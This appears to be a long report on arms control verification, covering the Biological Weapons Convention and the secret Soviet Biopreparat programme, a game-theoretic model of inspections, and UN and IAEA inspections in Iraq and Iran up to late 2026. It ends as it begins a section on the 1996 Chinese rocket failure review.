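On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which kill or disable people by spreading disease, without asking for anything in return. The country would limit its research to defences such as vaccines. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned these weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

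### Why America gave up its germs

The United States had made biological weapons since the Second World War. In the 1960s its field trials in the Pacific suggested that an aircraft could infect people over a very large area. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, thought this was a reason to stop making them. Many countries that could not afford nuclear weapons could afford biological ones. A country with a nuclear arsenal therefore gained little from biological weapons and would be in much more danger if others copied them. They also take days to work, depend on the wind and may infect the attacker's own troops. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled Nixon saying that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

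A government that will hold back no matter what its rival does must find being exploited (S) no worse than a race (R). Its required trust is then zero, so it can disarm even if it expects to be cheated. If Soviet leaders preferred advancing alone (T) to mutual restraint (C), America would hold back and the Soviet Union would advance, as both did.

### What the convention prohibited

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban also covers weapons and equipment for delivering them. Members had nine months to destroy what they already had. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of such weapons in war.

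The convention's ban depends on what a government intends to do with its germs. Unlike a banned missile, a tank of anthrax bacteria does not prove a violation by itself, because it could be used to make either a weapon or a vaccine. The convention also does not forbid research.

A British draft of 1969 would have let the UN secretary-general investigate complaints that a country had used biological weapons. Under the final treaty, complaints go instead to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself. Soviet leaders had long resisted foreign inspectors, and Western officials doubted that inspectors could find a programme small enough to fit in a few rooms. Western officials accepted the risk because they thought a cheater would gain little. The United States also gave up almost nothing by signing, since Nixon had already renounced the weapons.

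### A drug company run by a general

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, persuaded officials that the new science of molecular biology could produce better ones. They set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation run by an army officer. Its main institutes developed weapons, though it also made vaccines and medicines.

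Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the programme, later described two layers of cover story. Outsiders were told that the institutes did civilian biology, and many of the staff were told that the work was secret because it was for defence. Only a smaller group knew that it was for attack. Scientists at Obolensk, near Moscow, bred bacteria that resisted antibiotics, while those at Vector, an institute in Siberia, worked on smallpox and other viruses. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime production run of less than a year. The armed forces also ran their own laboratories.

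Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's first deputy director, wrote in his 1999 memoir *Biohazard* that about 60,000 people worked on biological weapons at the height of the Soviet programme, roughly half of them in Biopreparat. The historian Anthony Rimmington has estimated that Biopreparat alone employed about 40,000, including some 9,000 scientists and engineers. These totals include many people who made ordinary medicines, so the number who worked on weapons was lower. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed former Soviet scientists for their 2012 history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, treated some of Alibek's claims with caution. They concluded that Biopreparat had turned few of its laboratory results into finished weapons before the Soviet Union collapsed.

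### The outbreak and the defectors

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a closed industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected a nearby military laboratory and raised the matter with Moscow in March 1980, but Western scientists disagreed about the cause for another twelve years. The biologist Matthew Meselson found the Soviet explanation plausible during the 1980s.

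Meselson changed his mind after going there. In 1992 he led a team that worked out where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. He and his colleagues reported in 1994 that on 2 April most of them had been in a narrow strip stretching about four kilometres downwind from the military compound. Farm animals had died further out along the same line. The compound may have released less than a gram of spores. By 1994 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had already admitted that the military was to blame.

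The outbreak pointed to one army laboratory but revealed nothing about Biopreparat. Western governments learned of its real work only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. Alibek, who had helped lead the programme, moved to the United States in 1992 and described it in detail. Biopreparat had kept its weapons work secret for about fifteen years, even though thousands of people worked there and American satellites regularly photographed its buildings.

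### What the cheating gained

In a war, the Soviet Union could have spread diseases that Western doctors could not treat. Other countries' restraint made its smallpox weapons more dangerous. The United States stopped routine vaccination in 1972, and most other countries had stopped by the early 1980s, after a worldwide campaign wiped out the disease. Meanwhile, Soviet laboratories were preparing the virus as a weapon against populations that were losing their immunity.

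Yet it is hard to find anything the Soviet Union could do with these weapons that it could not already do with thousands of nuclear warheads. It could not threaten anyone with them while it denied having them, and a large attack would have risked the nuclear reply that Nixon had in mind. The American judgement of 1969 therefore holds up fairly well for the United States, though less well in the case of a small attack that looked like a natural outbreak, because a government cannot retaliate if it does not know who attacked it. Many members had no nuclear deterrent of their own, so S could be very low for them.

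Because the Soviet Union hid its programme, the countries that complied also missed a chance to prepare. If they had known about Biopreparat in 1980, they could have kept larger stocks of vaccine and studied the strains it was breeding. After 1991 the United States paid to take apart the plant at Stepnogorsk and to find peaceful work for former weapons scientists, because it feared other governments might hire them.

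Biopreparat stayed hidden for longer than the eleven years that made cheating worthwhile in the earlier example of a repeated game. Soviet officials also had little to fear from discovery, because the United States no longer wanted biological weapons and was unlikely to restart its own programme as punishment.

Koch and colleagues nevertheless cite the convention as an agreement that countries cannot verify and will inevitably break, but that may still be valuable for setting international norms. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread over the past half-century. This is plausible, but many governments may also have avoided these weapons because they are awkward to use.

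### Whether Moscow thought America was cheating too

Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's renunciation was a trick and believed they were in a race. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he visited American sites as part of a Soviet delegation and found old weapons buildings abandoned or converted to other work. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report that accused the Americans.

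American agencies had given Soviet officials some reason for suspicion. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept about eleven grams of shellfish toxin after Nixon ordered the stocks destroyed. The amount was far too small for war, but keeping it showed that part of the government had ignored the president's order.

American intelligence had also deliberately encouraged the suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, reported in 2000 that double agents had fed Soviet military intelligence a false story that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. In a related operation, which the journalist David Wise described in *Cassidy's Run*, an army sergeant passed the Soviet Union misleading documents about nerve gas. Such operations were meant to make Soviet scientists waste effort on useless research.

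If Garthoff is right, the United States undermined its public renunciation of biological weapons by secretly giving the Soviet Union false evidence that it had not given them up. Renouncing a whole class of weapons is the kind of costly signal that Kydd thought could earn a rival's trust, but it cannot do so if the rival's best spies report that the renunciation is false.

The deception probably does not explain the whole Soviet programme. Soviet work on these weapons was decades old by then, and Ovchinnikov mainly argued that his country had fallen behind in biology. Officials also did not seem eager to learn the truth in 1991. Belief in an American programme may have mattered more to the scientists lower down, because it gave them a reason to think their work was necessary. Without the Soviet leadership's records, it is hard to tell how many of the people who approved the money sincerely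 believed that an American programme existed.

### Why biology is hard to police

A technology is dual-use if it has both military and civilian applications, as nearly all technology does. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that this creates two problems for arms control, depending on two features of the technology.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, so other countries can count battleships from a distance. When the two uses look alike, detecting a violation takes better spying or more intrusive inspections.

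*Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If only a few specialised sites use it, inspectors learn little beyond what they came to check. Governments are less willing to allow inspections when the technology is widely used, because each visit may expose other weapons or valuable trade secrets.

| | Used for few purposes | Used for many purposes |
|---|---|---|
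| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970. Few obstacles to an agreement. | Warships and aircraft. Countries can watch from outside or limit what inspectors see. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material. Countries need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. | Biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons and drones. Countries need inspections that they cannot tolerate. |

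Vaynman and Volpe call the last of these combinations a "dead zone". Military and civilian biology are hard to tell apart by almost every measure they use. Germs are microscopic, and the release at Sverdlovsk shows how little it takes to kill. Weapons and vaccines need much the same equipment, so Biopreparat could buy it openly. A factory can also switch quickly from one to the other, so a government needs no large stockpile that inspectors could find. Medicine, farming and industry use the same techniques, so thorough inspectors would have to enter a great many private laboratories.

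In a study of 24 military technologies, the most convincing evidence comes from those that changed over time. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and for space flight. A proposed freeze on missiles failed because the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet side refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so each side could tell them apart by satellite. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

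By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and the American and Soviet armed forces both relied on satellites for many tasks. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that such a ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections could create an unacceptable risk by disclosing information.

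The theory fits biology less well than it fits satellites. Vaynman and Volpe date the change in biology to 1953, when molecular biology began, but scientists developed genetic engineering only in the 1970s, and the industry based on it came later. Trade secrets were therefore a smaller obstacle in 1972 than they became in the 1990s. Chemical weapons also complicate the theory. As with germs, only specialised military units handle them, while the civilian industry is enormous. Yet governments agreed in 1993 on a chemical weapons treaty with inspections, after companies had pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their secrets. A chemical arsenal is harder to hide because it usually takes tonnes of material, but the example suggests that widespread civilian use does not by itself rule out inspection.

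### The visits of the 1990s

Britain and the United States raised Pasechnik's information privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, partly because they did not want a public quarrel to endanger the nuclear treaties they were negotiating. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied that the weapons programme existed and kept them away from some equipment. At Vector a worker told David Kelly, a British inspector, that the laboratory was working on smallpox, but more senior staff then denied it. The visitors left convinced that the programme was real, although they had not found a weapon.

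In April 1992 Yeltsin banned offensive work, and that September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open their sites to one another. Visits would begin with non-military sites, and the three governments would then agree on rules for military ones. British and American teams visited more Biopreparat plants in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams visited sites in Britain and the United States, including a wartime weapons factory in Indiana that the drug company Pfizer then owned.

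The visits were reciprocal, so whenever one side raised a suspicion, the other could demand access in return. The Russians used this right to question whether private drug companies were hiding an American programme, and the companies became more hostile to inspection. Some of the Russian suspicion may have been sincere, but it also let officials make the process unpleasant for the other side. The three governments never agreed on rules for the military sites, and the visits ended in the mid-1990s. Under this agreement, foreign inspectors never entered the army's laboratories at Sverdlovsk, Kirov and Sergiyev Posad, where evidence about weapons was most likely to be.

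### The inspection protocol of 2001

A larger group of countries had begun working on a permanent inspection system, with separate negotiators for measures to promote compliance and for the rules on investigations (United Nations, 1998). By 2001 they had a draft protocol that would have required countries to declare their most relevant sites, such as vaccine plants and biodefence laboratories. Inspectors would have made short visits to a random selection of these sites and could have investigated suspected violations more thoroughly.

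In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft inspection protocol. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the system would not increase confidence that countries were complying, and would put American defence work and business secrets at risk. These objections match the two problems that Vaynman and Volpe describe. Stronger inspections would have caught more cheating but also exposed more secrets.

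Many of America's allies thought an imperfect system was better than none, and they pointed out that American negotiators had helped to weaken the visits that the United States now called ineffective. Random visits would have had some value even if they found no weapons, because a cheating government would have had to keep its cover story consistent at every declared site. But Biopreparat had maintained such a story for years, and the visits would not have covered laboratories that a government kept hidden.

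In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed some of the work that inspections might have exposed. American agencies had built a small germ factory from commercial parts and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials said these projects were defensive and therefore legal, because they helped the United States understand the threat. An inspector who found a similar project in Russia might well have called it a violation.

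### Where the talks stand in 2026

Governments did not return seriously to verification until 2022. That year Russia took accusations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine to the Security Council, which rejected its call for an investigation. A few weeks later a conference of the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, as the United States had proposed in 2021. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the conference, said this had broken "a 21-year-old deadlock".

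The group was supposed to finish in 2025 but did not. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text of their final report. Agreement may be further off than this figure suggests, because every country has to accept the whole report, and any of them can withdraw its approval of earlier parts if the whole fails. Russia and Iran have raised the most objections in recent sessions. The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December.

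Even if the delegates succeed, the draft would only set up another working group to discuss verification, without creating inspections. In August the United States questioned whether the group's results could be legally binding, and delegates negotiated over what it might discuss. A compromise recorded in a United Nations transcript lists prohibited activities, germs and toxins and their quantities, and equipment for delivering them, all taken from the first article of the convention.

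Old suspicions still shape the talks. Russia wants countries to report on their military laboratories abroad, and Iran has submitted a paper on banning attacks on peaceful biological facilities. Governments also disagree about exports. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that some want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep the right to refuse sales that could help someone build a weapon.

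President Trump offered a different approach in September 2025, when he told the United Nations that his government would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Kremlin welcomed the idea. The *Georgetown Security Studies Review* article *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that such a system could help members collect and compare information, but could not replace a verification regime, which they have not agreed to. Software might detect an odd pattern in published research or equipment purchases, but somebody would still have to visit the laboratory to find out what the equipment was for.

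Bencini warned in August that without an agreement in December the whole process "risks imploding". Some delegates are already asking whether a different forum would work better, and Richard Guthrie of CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol. That might make it easier to investigate a suspected attack, but the protocol bans only the use of biological weapons, so it would not help find a secret programme before an attack.

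## Weapons inspections in Iraq and Iran

In 2001 the United States rejected inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because inspectors might have learned about more than germ weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, see this worry as the main obstacle to limiting arms of any kind. They argue that a government can always prove it is complying by letting its rival inspect, so fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control fails. Governments often refuse inspections because of the transparency–security trade-off, in which the access that would reassure a rival may also help it win a war or an arms race.

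### A model of inspection

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B can arm and state A can monitor it. The two dispute something of lasting value, such as territory, and play the same round again and again:

1. A either acts against B, for example by attacking it or building up its own forces, or offers a division of whatever is in dispute.
2. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leads to conflict.
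3. If B accepts, it chooses whether to spend money on arming. If the attempt succeeds, A finds out at once. If it fails, B can try again in the next round.
4. A receives a signal, which may expose a failed attempt and is more likely to do so if B is open. The signal never accuses an innocent B.

Opening up to inspectors also helps A and hurts B in any later conflict, even if B never arms, because the inspectors may recruit spies or identify targets.

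Without a deal, B stays closed and arms itself, and A knows it. The appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* points out that B's secrecy then only protects its chances in a fight, since A already knows its intentions.

In a deal, B promises not to arm and A offers it a better share in return. The transparency condition is that monitoring must catch B often enough that B does not gain from arming secretly. The security condition is that monitoring must not strengthen A too much. Otherwise no division can satisfy both A, which could exploit what it has learned, and B, which could shut out the monitors and arm.

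Suppose A and B are disputing something worth 10 points over the whole future. In a conflict, A gets 6, B gets 3 and 1 is lost. A deal avoids that loss, but A will want at least 6, so B can get at most 4. If B arms successfully, it gets 8. Each attempt takes 0.2 points from B and succeeds one time in five. Without inspectors, A has a 20 per cent chance of noticing a failed attempt. Inspectors raise that chance, but each increase of 20 percentage points also gives A information that would shift 0.1 points from B to A in a conflict. The table shows what B can expect from each choice.

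| Chance that A detects a failed attempt | Keeping the deal (at most) | Arming in secret | Shutting monitors out and arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no inspectors) | 4.00 | 4.44 | – |
| 40% | 3.90 | 4.20 | 3.80 |
| 60% | 3.80 | 3.96 | 3.80 |
| 80% | 3.70 | 3.72 | 3.80 |
| 100% | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3.80 |

B will keep the deal only if it does at least as well as it would by cheating in secret or expelling the inspectors, and it never does. At levels up to 60 per cent, B does better by cheating in secret. At 100 per cent, B no longer gains from secret cheating, but A has learned so much, and wants so large a share, that B does better by expelling the inspectors. At the levels in between, B also does better by breaking the deal. If inspectors revealed only a fifth as much, 80 per cent would be enough, because B would get up to 3.94 from the deal, compared with 3.91 from secret cheating and 3.80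 from expelling the inspectors.

When the alternative to a deal is conflict, as here, the two conditions reduce to

D(q + (1 − q)m) ≥ x + qg (transparency)

g ≤ D − x (security).

D is what conflict destroys (1 in the example), q is the chance that an attempt succeeds (0.2), and m is the chance that A detects a failed one. The information A gains improves its outcome in a conflict by g and worsens B's by the same amount. B's temptation, x, is how much better it expects to do by making an attempt than by going straight to conflict (0.8). A weapon that B could build faster, or that would shift power further, raises x and makes both conditions harder to meet.

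Coe and Vaynman conclude that if monitoring revealed only whether B was arming, a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat, because A would see B start to arm and could respond just as it would have without a deal. But they also assume that B cannot get far in a single round. If an attempt had an even chance of succeeding before A saw the signal, x would be 2.3. Peace saves only 1 point, so even perfect monitoring that leaked nothing could not support a deal. The conclusion therefore holds only if A has time to respond. A must also stay ready to respond, which the United States failed to do during the test moratorium.

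The trade-off is smallest when the banned activity happens at a few large sites with no other secrets nearby. Plants that make uranium or plutonium for bombs are big, slow and hard to disguise. Turning that material into a weapon takes much less space and can pass for ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would have to visit many military bases to rule it out.

### What Iraq destroyed and what it hid

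In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered the country to give up all nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would check the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check the nuclear one. Severe economic sanctions would stay in place until Iraq complied.

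*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter that draws on recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings captured in 2003, reports that he next sent his scientists back to work on enriching uranium. Then, fearing another attack, he had the weapons destroyed, but in secret and along with many of the records. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil advised declaring only what the inspectors already knew about. At Rashdiya, engineers stripped a centrifuge laboratory to its frame and removed the topsoil outside so that nobody would find traces of enriched uranium. Iraq had thus destroyed much of the evidence it later needed to prove that it had disarmed.

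Iraq also obstructed the inspectors. In September 1991 Iraqi officials tried to stop a team from leaving a car park with documents about the nuclear programme. In July 1995 Iraq admitted having had a biological weapons programme but denied ever putting germs into weapons.

Kamil fled to Jordan on 7 August 1995 and began talking to inspectors and American intelligence. Eleven days later an Iraqi security officer hinted that the inspectors should look at Kamil's chicken farm, where his former colleagues had locked boxes of weapons records in a henhouse. The CIA concluded in 2004 that revealing the records was a real attempt at disclosure, and that major concealment had ended in 1995. At the time, though, the records made the inspectors more suspicious because they showed how much Iraq had managed to hide. UNSCOM began investigating the concealment itself and asked to enter more military sites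 and Saddam's palaces.

### Spies among the inspectors

The Special Security Organization, which had hidden the weapons programmes, also protected Saddam. Inspectors who questioned its officers or walked through his palaces would learn how he protected himself, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the *Washington Post* that American agencies had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in the UN's monitoring gear without UNSCOM's knowledge.

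Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors in August 1998, gave way in November under threat of attack, then reversed itself again. The inspectors left on 16 December, and American and British forces bombed the country for four days. *Sanctions with Inspectors* describes the targets as suspected nuclear sites, but the list was much wider. A month later, the military analyst William Arkin reported in the *Washington Post* that about half of some 100 targets belonged to the regime's own apparatus, including palaces and security services. Only 13 were related to chemical or biological weapons or missiles.

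The choice of targets suggests that Saddam was right to fear for his security. It does not prove that inspectors helped find them, since a palace is easy to see from the air. Inspections could, however, reveal who worked inside and how they communicated.

### Two explanations for Iraq's refusal

Coe and Vaynman think the trade-off explains why the United States and Iraq never reached a deal. They cite recordings in which Saddam's officials worried that a new request from the inspectors would endanger the regime, and say that nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sensitive sites such as the palaces and the security organization. They believe that without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse any inspection and there would have been no war in 2003.

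*Sanctions with Inspectors* puts more weight on Saddam's belief that the sanctions would continue whatever he did. In August 1991 he complained to his advisers that he had given up everything and had not received "even a piece of bread" in return. In March 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said her government did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. A US law passed in October 1998 made it American policy to remove Saddam. He told his advisers more than once that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, later said that his strategy could work only if Washington could credibly lift the sanctions, and that American politics ruled this out.

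The two explanations account for different Iraqi actions. The papers in the henhouse would not have helped anyone to kill Saddam, so the trade-off cannot explain why Iraq hid them. Iraqi officials withheld them because they feared that every new admission would bring more punishment, and released them once Kamil had probably revealed their contents. The trade-off is more convincing from 1996, since it explains why the palaces caused so much trouble. But by 1998 Iraq was refusing to cooperate even at sites with no link to Saddam's safety, which is better explained by its lack of hope that the sanctions would be lifted.

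The second explanation also reveals a gap in how Coe and Vaynman apply their model to Iraq. In the model, A rewards B for keeping its promise. If A won't give the reward, B expects to be about as well off whether or not it allows inspections, and it would not benefit even from an inspection that leaked nothing. American officials might have been more willing to lift sanctions if they had been surer that Iraq had disarmed, but Albright's statement suggests that many of them wanted Saddam gone regardless.

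For the same reason, better inspections alone would probably not have prevented the war. Saddam readmitted inspectors in November 2002, and Hans Blix, who led them, recalled an almost frantic Iraqi effort to find evidence for them. But President George W. Bush had already said that April that he had decided Saddam needed to go. After the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had no banned weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, but that Saddam planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Lasting reassurance would therefore also have required permanent inspections.

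### How strong is the evidence?

Coe and Vaynman call arms control exceedingly rare but do not count the agreements that states have made or failed to make. To show the scale of arming, they instead report that the world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, about 2.2 per cent of its output. Iraq and their two other settings, the Cold War and the years between the world wars, account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending over two centuries. The cases were therefore large, but these figures do not show how much of the spending a milder trade-off would have saved.

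Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, and the British Admiralty expected to learn of a new one from spies or newspapers, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on aircraft and soldiers would have required governments to tell civilian factories from military ones and count trained reserves. Inspectors had managed this in defeated Germany, but Britain refused to accept them at home because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain was partly worried that France might then stop believing a British promise to defend it.

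Coe and Vaynman compare pairs of Cold War negotiations over similar weapons. One pair is the failed missile freeze of 1964 and the limits that satellites made possible in 1972. American officials had privately disliked the idea of inspectors in missile factories as much as Soviet officials did, and the later agreement avoided inspectors by limiting launchers, which satellites could count, instead of missiles. This is good evidence because the same two countries reached an agreement once they could monitor each other from outside. But Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in their appendix that a freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union far behind in missile numbers. By 1972 it had largely caught up.

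The missile treaty of 1987 fits the theory, but leaders who want a deal for other reasons may also talk themselves into thinking that inspections carry little risk. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet general staff, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him. They came to see much of the military's secrecy as a way to hide incompetence, which made inspections look less dangerous to them. Coe and Vaynman measure the trade-off mainly by what officials said about it, and such statements can be excuses. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, counting on Moscow to refuse.

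The evidence therefore shows that officials in very different countries took the trade-off seriously and that it shaped which weapons they limited. It does not establish that the trade-off is the main reason arms control fails, because Coe and Vaynman chose only a handful of cases and other causes were at work in each. The Biological Weapons Convention also fits the theory poorly. The theory predicts no agreement when outsiders cannot see inside laboratories and the temptation to cheat is strong. Both were evidently true of the Soviet program, yet the two governments signed the convention.

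### The Iran agreement of 2015

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent needed for a bomb. IAEA inspectors closely watched its reactors and centrifuge plants. They had no routine access to military bases, although Iran had reportedly tested explosives for nuclear weapons at some of them. Inspectors could ask to visit a base, but settling a dispute over access could take up to 24 days.

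Coe and Vaynman think this division made sense. The United States learned little else of military value from watching a centrifuge plant, whereas visits to bases could have given it a list of targets. They warned critics that Iran might have refused an agreement that required perfect transparency.

President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He complained, among other things, that inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites. The IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. Iran had opened its plants to inspectors and still lost much of the sanctions relief it received in return, which gave its leaders a reason much like Saddam's to doubt future promises. Iran broke the agreement's limits step by step from 2019 and cut back the inspections from 2021.

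### Inspections after the attacks of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next day. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, so the visit never took place. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, relays a Reuters report that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was. On 22 June American aircraft bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, although Radio Farda reported in November 2025 that inspectors had since visited some undamaged sites.

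The IAEA estimated that on the day the bombing began Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) stresses that this is an old estimate, not a current inventory, and that an agency's failure to verify the material's location does not prove that anyone has diverted it.

A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. According to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, attacks hit nuclear facilities again. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its reporting obligations, the first such referral in 20 years. In mid-November inspectors still could not visit the bombed sites, though they had been able to visit the nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

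Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, told the board that month that his country would not accept "being bombed on the one hand" while others demanded detailed information about its sites (Mehr News Agency, *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*). Iran would judge each request separately and reconsider which inspectors to admit, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*. In a joint statement, Iran, China and Russia said full inspections would require credible guarantees against further attack (Al-Ahed News, *Iran, China, Russia Set Conditions for Resuming IAEA Inspections*).

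Iran has also made accusations that outsiders cannot confirm. In September 2026 its delegation said others had used information exposed by earlier breaches of confidentiality to sabotage its facilities. Al-Ahed News' *Iran Accuses IAEA of Credibility Crisis Over Nuclear Site Attacks* reports the charge without naming a document or an inspector, and the outlet is close to Hezbollah, an ally of Iran. On 15 November a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the IAEA's request to inspect the damaged sites was probably meant to measure how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

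The attackers did not need inspectors to learn where Natanz and Fordow were, because Iranian exiles had exposed Natanz in 2002 and Western governments had revealed Fordow in 2009. Inspections might still have supplied details of what was inside, though this is unconfirmed. Gharibabadi was guessing at the agency's motive, but inspectors could have the effect he fears whatever they intend. If they reported that the enriched uranium was intact in a particular tunnel, the United States and Israel would know where to strike next.

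Both conditions in Coe and Vaynman's model have become harder to meet since 2015. Iran may already hold material close to weapons grade, so a secret attempt to build a bomb could succeed sooner and monitoring would have to be better. Its rivals have attacked twice, so the same information is more dangerous to reveal. A government would also refuse access if it wanted to hide uranium for a bomb or keep something to bargain with. As in Iraq, the motive cannot be determined from the refusal alone.

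### Inspecting without seeing everything

Negotiators have found several ways to make inspection less revealing, each of which leaves some doubt.

| Method | What it keeps secret | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Whatever is indoors or underground | What a building or tunnel contains |
| Limits on launchers instead of missiles | The missiles' design and number | Whether spare missiles exist elsewhere |
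| A sensor that answers one question | Everything else about the object | Whether banned work goes on at another site |
| Visits to civilian plants only | Military bases | Whether anyone is designing or testing a weapon |
| A neutral inspectorate that reports only compliance or violation | Details that a rival could use | Whether its staff pass on secrets or overlook cheating |

Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors at Votkinsk had a sensor of this kind in addition to the neutron detector. It was an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which identified a missile by measuring part of it inside its canister. But Soviet officials later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than agreed, according to Coe and Vaynman. American negotiators could accept that Moscow might still hide a few missiles, but a few hidden bombs would matter much more in Iran because it currently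 has none.

An inspectorate meant to be neutral can still be used for spying, as UNSCOM was. The 2015 agreement reduced this risk by generally limiting inspectors to nationals of countries with diplomatic relations with Iran, which excluded Americans. A foreign agency could still recruit an inspector of another nationality or steal the reports.

In November 2026 the IAEA proposed "incremental steps" towards normal inspections. As one such step, Iran might bring its enriched uranium to an agreed place outside the tunnels, where inspectors could weigh it without seeing where it had been and compare the result with the June 2025 figure of 440.9 kilograms. Iran would first need some assurance that nobody would bomb the convoy. If the uranium weighed only 350 kilograms, the inspectors could not tell from the weight alone whether the rest lay under rubble or in another tunnel.

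## Sharing safety knowledge with a rival: rockets, nuclear weapons and AI

Inspectors who check a rival's compliance may learn military secrets incidentally, but engineers who help a rival make a dangerous machine safer share knowledge deliberately, and the rival may use it for other purposes. Two American satellite makers were accused of sharing such knowledge after a Chinese rocket crashed in 1996.

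### The Long March failure of 1996

On 15 February 1996, a Long March 3B rocket tipped over before clearing its launch tower at Xichang in south-western China. It flew roughly level with the ground and hit a hillside after 22 seconds, destroying a nearby village. Chinese officials reported six deaths, but other estimates are as high as 100. The rocket was carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite that the American company Loral had built.

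Insurers had paid almost $500 million for failed Chinese launches, and they would not cover more until outside experts had reviewed the Chinese investigation. China Great Wall Industry Corporation, the state company that sold the launches, asked Wah Lim, a Loral vice-president, to lead the review. He recruited retired experts and engineers from Loral, its competitor Hughes and the German company Daimler-Benz Aerospace. In April and May they questioned Chinese engineers in Palo Alto and Beijing and toured the places where China assembled and tested guidance equipment.

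The Chinese investigators had traced the crash to a broken wire in the inner frame of the inertial measurement unit, the part of the guidance system that measures the rocket's orientation. The reviewers objected that this did not explain all the data the rocket had sent back. They named two other possible faults, in a part called the follow-up frame and in a feedback circuit, and recommended testing all three. They also advised China to simulate the whole flight, tighten its quality control and add backup parts so that no single failure could bring a rocket down.

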